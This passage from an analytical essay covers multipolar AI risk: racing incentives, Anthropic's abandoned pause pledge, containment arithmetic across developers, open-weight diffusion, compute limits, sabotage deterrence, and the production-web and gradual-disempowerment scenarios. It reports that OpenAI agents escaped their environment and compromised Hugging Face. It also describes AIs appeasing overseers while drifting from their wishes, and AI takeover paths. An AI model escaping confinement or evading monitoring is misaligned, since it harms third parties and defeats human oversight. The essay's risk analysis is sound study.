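Sharing evidence of danger can speed up a race too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn the world about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. In the model, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. Paying for reports produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to cause a rival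 to speed up. Warning a narrower audience confidentially can reduce that effect.

### The case for and against one project

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. In their model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50% when μ and e are both 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly shows that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

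Teams could instead reduce the enmity between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to companies that promise to share extraordinary profits. Losing the race would then be less bad for a company. If such a promise lowered enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5, five separate teams would face a 60% risk instead of 80%.

Merging also reduces the number of systems that could fail, an argument the 2013 model leaves out because it counts only the winner's system. In the earlier example of five companies that each had a 95% chance of handling their first dangerous model safely, the chance that at least one would fail was 23%. A single project using the same methods would have a 5% chance of failing. The advantage of merging is smaller if the other companies could contain the damage from a failure.

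In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought describes the effects of a merger as very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

A single Western project would have no Western rivals to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs. It would also probably work more closely with the American government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought believed all this would make it easier to stage a coup, or to build an AI with secret loyalties without anyone noticing.

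Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law might limit its other activities. But a project that became powerful enough could abandon these rules, whereas competitors restrain a company whether or not it wants them to.

A merger could reduce the chance of disaster while making success much worse for everyone outside the project. The 2013 model does not capture this drawback, because any controlled AI counts as a success in it, whatever the winner does with the AI, and the losers' fear of the winner appears only as enmity.

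Forethought also doubted that a merger would do much to end the race. Regulation could restrain Western companies without merging them, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can also improve safety, because companies have reason to find faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

Merging the American projects could make competition with China less dangerous or more so. If pooling all American computing power turned a six-month lead into a year, the merged project would have twice as long to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might pool its own resources or try harder to steal the American models. A project that politicians had created to beat China might also be hard to stop when stopping mattered most.

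Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. If the government could protect several companies well enough, security would no longer be much of a reason to merge them.

An international project would spread control more widely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might develop AGI together. In an accompanying interview, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discusses whether the first developer could become a de facto world government. She also considers treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, instead of a weapon or a science project, under an arrangement like Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

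Members of a single international project would still have to agree on voting rules and on what the machine is for. The three governments in the earlier example, whose preferences ran in a circle, would have the same difficulty inside the project. It could end the race between China and the United States only if both joined, and a coalition led by the United States might intensify that race.

Rivals can cooperate without merging. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Such a pact leaves several centres of power in place, but the leader must be able to offer something the follower wants more than the forbidden technology.

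*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether states need to race. Advocates of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases the dangers to the state that races, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the last point is right, a state can't treat its opponent's speed as fixed when it chooses its own.

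### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition has already changed what companies promise. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which is some evidence that rivals copy each other's safety measures as well as their products.

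On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

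Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability levels had turned out to be vague. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. A pause based on such evidence might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. Governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures on its own.

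The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to underestimate its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very costly pause.

The original commitment allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it might relax if others did less, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

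It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

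Both promises depend on evidence that is hard to get. Companies have stronger models than they release, so a leader may not know that it is leading. The leader that Fudenberg and Koh describe, by contrast, can stop because it sees how far behind its rival is. One careless competitor is also enough to cancel the promise to match the others.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but noted that a pause would have been a far more credible warning, because people will be less alarmed by a company that reports a high risk but releases the model anyway. On balance they preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

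Others were angrier. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted the company held responsible for making the promise.

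Mowshowitz also feared that Anthropic could now justify almost any release by pointing to a worse competitor. This objection is more serious for the future. When companies could either race or slow down, the outcome depends on what they expect of each other, and a company that announces it won't stop alone gives its rivals less reason to hold back. Anthropic would reply that its rivals weren't holding back anyway. A promise to stop if others stop could help both sides if each could check what the other was doing.

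Williams and Freund thought that a company that blamed a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules based on those for aircraft, including technical testing of the most capable models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). A government that could make every company slow down would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

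According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI unilaterally paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An accident like this can harm the company that causes it through lawsuits and lost customers, which gives the company a reason to pause even if its rivals don't. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

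## Capability control when many developers build

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's environment did their damage at Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI confined its models. In Bostrom's scheme, a project applies capability control to its own system. When many organisations build powerful systems, people also need protection from systems that belong to somebody else, so they have to influence what the owners do. Capability control then includes constraints that outsiders impose on projects.

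### What one careful developer can protect

Boxing is worth doing whatever other developers do, because it removes one possible source of disaster. But it doesn't protect against a system that somebody else has connected to the internet, and it delays any help from the boxed system. Suppose an unconfined AI finds a flaw in a hospital's software and exploits it within an hour. A boxed AI finds the same flaw and writes a repair in ten minutes, but its developers need a day to check anything that leaves the box. They are right to check, since the repair might itself be harmful, but the hospital stays exposed until they finish.

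Stunting works less well under competition. A developer that withholds knowledge from its system gets a less useful product, and customers can buy the missing knowledge elsewhere. One participant in *Superintelligence 13* proposed keeping an AI ignorant of a list of taboo subjects, including weapons, genetics, computers and programming languages, so that it would pose little danger if it escaped. The participant accepted that its uses would be limited but thought it would make a good service robot. Programming is now one of the main things AI companies sell. A company that followed the list would give up much of its income, and there would be almost as many systems that can break into computers as before.

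Tripwires keep more of their value, because an alarm at one company can warn everyone who trains similar models if that company shares it. Systems at companies without tripwires can cross the same line without setting off an alarm, and outsiders may learn of it only from the damage. A company that stops alone also loses ground to competitors. OpenAI said that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

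### The weakest developer and the strongest

A burglar can get into a building with five street doors if one is unlocked. If the building also has five fire extinguishers, one that works may be enough to put out a small fire.

Safety depends on the weakest developer when a single escaped system can do irreversible harm and nobody can stop it. It depends on the strongest when one well-controlled system can protect everybody, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before an escaped system can use them. Take the five companies from the earlier example, each with an independent 0.95 chance of containing its system:

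P(all five hold) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

P(at least one holds) = 1 − 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.9999997

With the same companies taking the same precautions, the chance of disaster is nearly one in four if one escape is enough to cause it, but about one in three million if one contained system is enough to prevent it.

Each additional developer lowers the chance that every developer's containment holds. With twenty developers, each 95% reliable, that chance falls to 36%, and each would need to be 99.7% reliable to raise it to 95%. Improving the least reliable developer helps most. Suppose four developers are 99% reliable and a fifth is 70% reliable, so that all five hold 67% of the time. If the first four make their failures ten times rarer, the figure rises only to 70%. If the fifth reaches 90% reliability instead, it rises to 86%. A careful company may therefore do more good by giving its containment methods to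 its competitors than by perfecting them.

Most dangers probably lie between the two extremes, because defenders can stop some escaped systems but not others. If they stop each one with probability d, each developer causes a disaster with probability 0.05(1 − d). For five developers, the total risk is 23% when d is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 2.5% when it is 0.9. The value of d differs between fields. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast, so the weakest developer probably matters more in biology than in computer security.

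These figures assume that the developers fail independently. Suppose each is still 95% reliable, but four of the five percentage points of risk come from one flaw in containment software that they all use. The chance that all five hold rises to 91%, because failures tend to happen together. But the chance that none holds also rises, from one in 3.2 million to about one in 25. Shared weaknesses are therefore a concern for any plan that relies on one good system to defend against the others.

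### Rules from outside the project

A company cannot box its competitors' models for them, so somebody has to set a standard, find out who meets it and make the others comply. This resembles Bostrom's agency problem between a sponsor and its developers, with the public in the sponsor's place. But the public did not hire these developers and cannot dismiss them, so it needs the law to give auditors access to them.

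Dario Amodei has proposed five elements for an American law, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies would have to assess risks and submit to testing and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. The last two elements are a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

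In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to voluntarily bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. This would let people outside the company see its tripwires. But the developers most likely to fail are also the least likely to invite evaluators in, so a voluntary scheme does little to reduce the risk from the weakest developers.

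Mowshowitz supports most of these rules but disagrees with the belief behind them, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that made every developer as careful as the most careful one would make failures rarer but would not make the strongest systems safe.

### Copies that nobody can recall

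Rules for developers have little effect on a model once its weights are on other people's computers. The original developer can no longer choose what the model connects to, withhold knowledge from it, watch for alarms or switch it off. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simple ways of shutting an AI down, such as cutting off the power station that supplies it. That would not stop a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because the copies don't all depend on one power station.

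The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studied how American companies use Chinese models of this kind. In their joint report of November 2026, the chairmen wrote that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from two of the companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so if Alibaba found a dangerous fault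 in Qwen, it could not use a contract to make either of them stop using it.

*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in August 2026. Many other developers also build on them. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites a South Korean study of 1,845 models that local developers released between January and August. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, compared with 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 46.8%. A hidden fault in Qwen could therefore affect hundreds of products whose makers appear to be independent, like the shared flaw in the containment software.

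Download counts exaggerate the spread of dangerous abilities, because most downloads are of models too small to be a serious threat. According to a Hugging Face report, summarised in Chinese in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads for which the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%. But a single download of a large model is enough to put it beyond its developer's control.

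The House chairmen gave an example of how little time a developer gains by keeping a model to itself. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen added that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept this level of ability out of general circulation for about five months, which was useful if defenders spent that time repairing software.

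An ability can also spread without anyone publishing or stealing the weights. According to the chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and reproduce their abilities. Theft of the weights is worse for the owner because the thief gets the whole model at once, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. A thief who can choose among several comparable models will take the least protected one, so keeping this level of ability secure also depends on the developer with the weakest security.

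*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring companies to list the AI models in their products. The committees also wanted the United States to develop its own open models. That would make American companies less dependent on China, but an American model that anyone can download is just as difficult to recall as a Chinese one.

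Defenders benefit from open models too. Stan reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to investigate the breach. A ban on powerful open models would protect companies from some attackers, but it would also make them depend on the few developers that still had such models for their defence.

### Stunting by agreement

Stunting puts a developer at a disadvantage only if its competitors don't do the same. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that the leading companies do it together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold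 would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies really have to prove their safeguards at each step. But if nobody checked the proof, each company would decide for itself when it had done enough.

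OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a text continues with two particular words, and a model had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss:

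loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that AI developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of data, so they should track how good the predictions are. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they would show competitors how far the company had got. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models now get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks, while loss still shows progress. The measure has therefore stayed useful for longer than most tests.

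Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but saw two problems. One is that companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each encoding it in 200 bits. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their perplexities per piece are 4 and about 5.7. Measuring per letter would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had been trained on.

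His other objection was that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving as they want. OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A company could therefore keep to a perplexity limit without anyone knowing whether that limit was safe.

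Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought that as a limit it missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

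| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan feared that such a limit would encourage companies to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. But Kaplan reports that Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the table is stronger evidence against using loss alone than against Pachocki's whole proposal.

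Kaplan preferred a score for the finished model, combined with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside each company would check the figures. Amodei has suggested a different kind of stunting, in which companies would wait a set number of days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

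Any of these agreements protects member companies from one another, but not from a developer that stays out. If the members stop at some level of capability and the best outsider is five months behind, the outsider could reach that level about five months later, though it might take longer without new answers from the members' models to train on. The members would then have to decide whether to let it overtake them, and their agreement would probably break down unless governments could restrain the outsider too.

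### Limits on computing power

Governments can stunt a foreign project's systems by restricting its computing power, for example through export controls on advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms because few companies make the best ones, and large numbers of them fill conspicuous buildings and use a great deal of electricity.

However, better algorithms weaken this control. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as a frontier model only above that number. A treaty that covered only larger training runs would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

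Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. After two years, developers who respect a fixed limit on computing power can build systems that would once have needed eight times as much. To hold ability constant, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level and inspect many more, smaller data centres. They would have to lower the limit more quickly if AI automated research more quickly.

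Unlike controls on developers, limits on computing power still work to some extent after a model has spread. A stolen copy can't run without chips, and running a million copies at once takes a great many of them.

States also have to verify that others comply. Mowshowitz lists a chip security bill among those that Amodei supports. Its 2025 version would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, and the chips used to run models that answer customers' questions can also be used to train a new model. To check, inspectors would need access to the data centres, where they might learn commercial and military secrets.

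Random inspections are more likely to catch widespread violations than isolated ones. If inspectors visit 40 of 200 declared data centres, they have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of ten that are breaking the rules. If only one is breaking them, the chance is 20%, and if that centre is undeclared, the chance is zero. Large training runs have so far been hard to hide, but dangerous models become easier to train in secret as the computing power they require falls.

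### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot verify what its rival is doing might threaten to wreck the rival's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to interfere, starting with spying and covert sabotage and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position and could make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

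The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the timing is different. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project. Let w be the chance that the project will give its owner dominance, L the rival's loss if it does, q the chance that sabotage prevents this, and C the expected cost of retaliation. The rival gains from an attack only if

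qwL > C.

If L is 100, q is 0.5 and C is 5, the rival attacks only once w is above 10%. In a slow takeoff, it might watch w climb from 2% to 10% over several years, with time to issue warnings and negotiate. In a fast takeoff, w could pass 10% and approach 100% within weeks, and the rival might not notice the change if the leader kept its best models private.

The threat also needs a clear trigger, because a deterrent is useless unless the other side knows what sets it off. A laboratory tripwire, by contrast, may work best if the AI doesn't know about it. A participant in *Superintelligence 13* compared Bostrom's tripwires to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which destroys the world automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. In the film, the Soviet Union has not yet announced the machine when an American general orders an attack. States have no agreed measure of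 a dangerous AI project, and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows how easily a state relying on a single number could attack the less capable system.

A false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Even a justified threat could make projects less safe, because a project that expects an attack has reason to hide its work, keep copies of its model in several places and hurry, all of which make its system harder to control. Sabotage also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If three companies are nearly level, the attacker has to strike all three or accept a different winner. Missile strikes on data centres would not delete a model that people in many countries have already downloaded.

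## Motivation selection when every developer chooses its own goals

A state has little reason to sabotage a foreign project if it expects the resulting AI to have goals that everyone can accept. In Bostrom's main scenario, one project could achieve this alone by giving its system good goals. If the system then gained a decisive strategic advantage, later projects with worse goals would never get far enough to affect the outcome. Without that advantage, a well-motivated system is one among many, and its developer has no influence over the others' goals.

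Judging which goals are good is also harder when there are many systems. An AI that loyally serves its company may be exactly what that company wanted, but a hundred such AIs, each loyal to a different company, could together produce an outcome that none of the companies wanted.

### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted the ways people can hand tasks to AI by counting the people and the systems. A bakery can illustrate all four cases:

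- Single/single: a baker asks one AI to run the shop's website. The AI has to understand what the baker wants and do it.
- Single/multi: the baker has one AI that buys ingredients and another that sets prices. The first buys a lot of cream because it is cheap that week. The second raises the price of cream cakes because they are selling well. Customers buy fewer cakes, and the cream goes off.
- Multi/single: three partners own the bakery and share one AI. One wants to open a second shop, one wants higher profits now and one wants to close on Sundays.
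- Multi/multi: every bakery in town has its own AI, and so do the flour mills, the landlords and many of the customers.

An institution can count as a single human in this scheme if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when an institution is united enough.

Most of the 2014 methods belong to the single/single case. Direct specification, domesticity and augmentation are ways for one project to get one system whose goals it accepts. Indirect normativity is multi/single, since one machine would work out everyone's wishes and carry them out. Incentive methods can use other powerful agents, but only as part of the environment that keeps the project's own system in line. None of the eight methods covers how large numbers of systems with different owners should treat one another.

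Critch and Krueger argued that success in the first case would soon lead to the fourth. Once one system is powerful and does what its owner wants, outsiders will want some control over it. Its makers may also disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. They can sell copies for money, and other research groups will try to reproduce what they see. This describes the AI industry of 2026 quite well.

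Progress on aligning a single system can therefore do harm. If a breakthrough lets many companies release systems that each serve a different customer, those systems will start to interact before anyone has studied how. Critch and Krueger distinguished the benefits of research from those of deployment. Knowing how to align one system helps researchers who study many systems, but releasing many well-aligned systems too early could still destabilise society. Companies that trust their own systems may also be more willing to race.

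Critch and Krueger didn't claim that people would fail to cope. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That was fast for a treaty, but it would be too slow for a problem like the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted and share prices plunged within minutes.

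### Ten loyal systems and one bad result

Suppose ten companies raise pigs, and each has an AI manager that has exactly its company's goals. Giving antibiotics to healthy pigs adds 3 to a company's yearly profit, but it also breeds resistant bacteria, which cost each of the ten companies 1.

Each AI works out that using the antibiotic earns its company 3 and costs it 1, whatever the other nine do, so it recommends using it. When all ten companies use the drug, each gains 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off than if none had. No AI has deceived its owner or misunderstood an instruction. All ten could explain the problem perfectly and would still be right to advise their own companies to keep using the drug.

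Giving one of the AIs kinder goals hardly helps. If its company alone stops using the drug, that company's loss grows from 7 to 9, while each other company's loss shrinks from 7 to 6. That company is then the most likely to go bankrupt. A tax of 3 on using the drug would solve the problem, because each company would then lose 1 by using it. A binding agreement would also solve it, and ten loyal AIs might be good at negotiating one, since every company would gain 7 from it.

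The same thing has often happened with human managers. AI makes the problem worse if it speeds up such races or weakens the institutions that normally stop them. According to two well-known arguments, it will do both.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. Software companies sell an AI assistant that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another because they close deals faster than people can. They come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

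People are content at first because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts can't find any harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

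Critch then changed the details, but all the versions end the same way. In one version the assistant replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give in. In the fastest version, programs that bargain on their own behalf have deals with almost every major company by day 150.

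Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the rest walk on and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away. He argued that aligning or shutting down one AI or one company likewise may not stop the production web, because competition will lead another to take its place. He wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the agents.

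Paul Christiano objected that the story depends on badly aligned machines. In it, even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the shareholders die with everyone else. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its board happy from week to week while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a textbook failure of alignment. He argued that a company that had solved the single/single problem would not have such an AI.

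Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. Each board accepts a small loss of alignment to keep up with its competitors and wishes the others would stop. These losses compound, so a system that preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about at each step preserves only 37% after ten thousand steps.

Christiano also doubted that caring about people is much of a handicap, and illustrated this with savings rates. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their returns, while one spends more on human welfare and reinvests 95%. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has fallen by only about a third. But if looking after people meant reinvesting only half, the share would fall by 99%. The dispute is therefore partly about how much looking after people would slow an owner's growth. Food and housing for everyone would be cheap in so rich an economy, but waiting for a person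 to approve each decision could be a severe disadvantage if competitors decide a thousand times faster.

Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. A few great powers control a large share of the world's economy and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on human extinction this century from a race between two or more cultures, and about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

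The production web story, as told, is weak evidence that perfectly loyal systems would destroy everyone, and Christiano's objection to it is good. The pig farms are a cleaner example, but the damage there is limited and easy to see. The production web is more convincing as a story about nearly loyal systems, which are the ones companies are likely to have.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to think the institutions themselves would weaken. They argued that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because these institutions have always needed people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work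 has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

If AI does the work, that reason disappears. A government that taxes AI companies' profits can ignore its citizens, and strikes achieve nothing when nobody is needed at work. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines even more attractive. The companies that gain can spend their money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so people lose influence over politics, culture and the economy at the same time.

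People might become richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose consumer spending makes up 70 of an economy of 100. If that spending doubles while the economy grows to 10,000, its share falls from 70% to 1.4%, and almost everything the economy produces is for something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, so that people can no longer afford basic necessities even though the world is very rich.

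In this account, no AI has to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". They added that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

If every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners would keep their power, and people who own little would lose theirs. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but everyone would be disempowered only if the owners lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose it, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anybody to supervise closely.

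*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, but it could fail if governments slowed AI down, and a gradual decline would give them more time to do so than a sudden takeover would.

### What agency theory can answer

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson responds to a scenario by Christiano in which automated companies and public bodies get steadily better at hitting easily measured targets, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and humans gradually lose control of them. Hanson thinks decades of economic research on principals and agents should make people less worried.

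Agents who know more than their principals can earn extra income, called agency rents. Hanson argued that rents should grow roughly in line with the work. If an agent does twice as much, its principal might lose twice as much to rents and missed opportunities, but would also get about twice the benefit. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses so large that people would be worse off than with no agent at all, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support this. The agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely smart, yet their rents are still modest. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom would be better off with cleverer ministers.

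Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario. He was worried about what the AIs would later do with them. Suppose AIs receive $5 of every $100 the economy earns and save all of it, while people receive the other $95 and save $15. AIs then own a quarter of all new capital, even though they received only 5% of the income and people became richer every year. An agency model covers the agent's job and pay, but not what the agent could do with decades of savings, such as hire an army.

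Principal-agent models also leave out some of the situations that people fear most. They nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts can enforce the contract, and very few have a principal who is less rational than the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gave the example of someone who pays for lower carbon dioxide levels and knows of only one safe way to achieve them. That person could end up rewarding an agent for a chemical reaction that kills everybody. Garrett said that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so obvious, and that this doesn't mean they can't happen.

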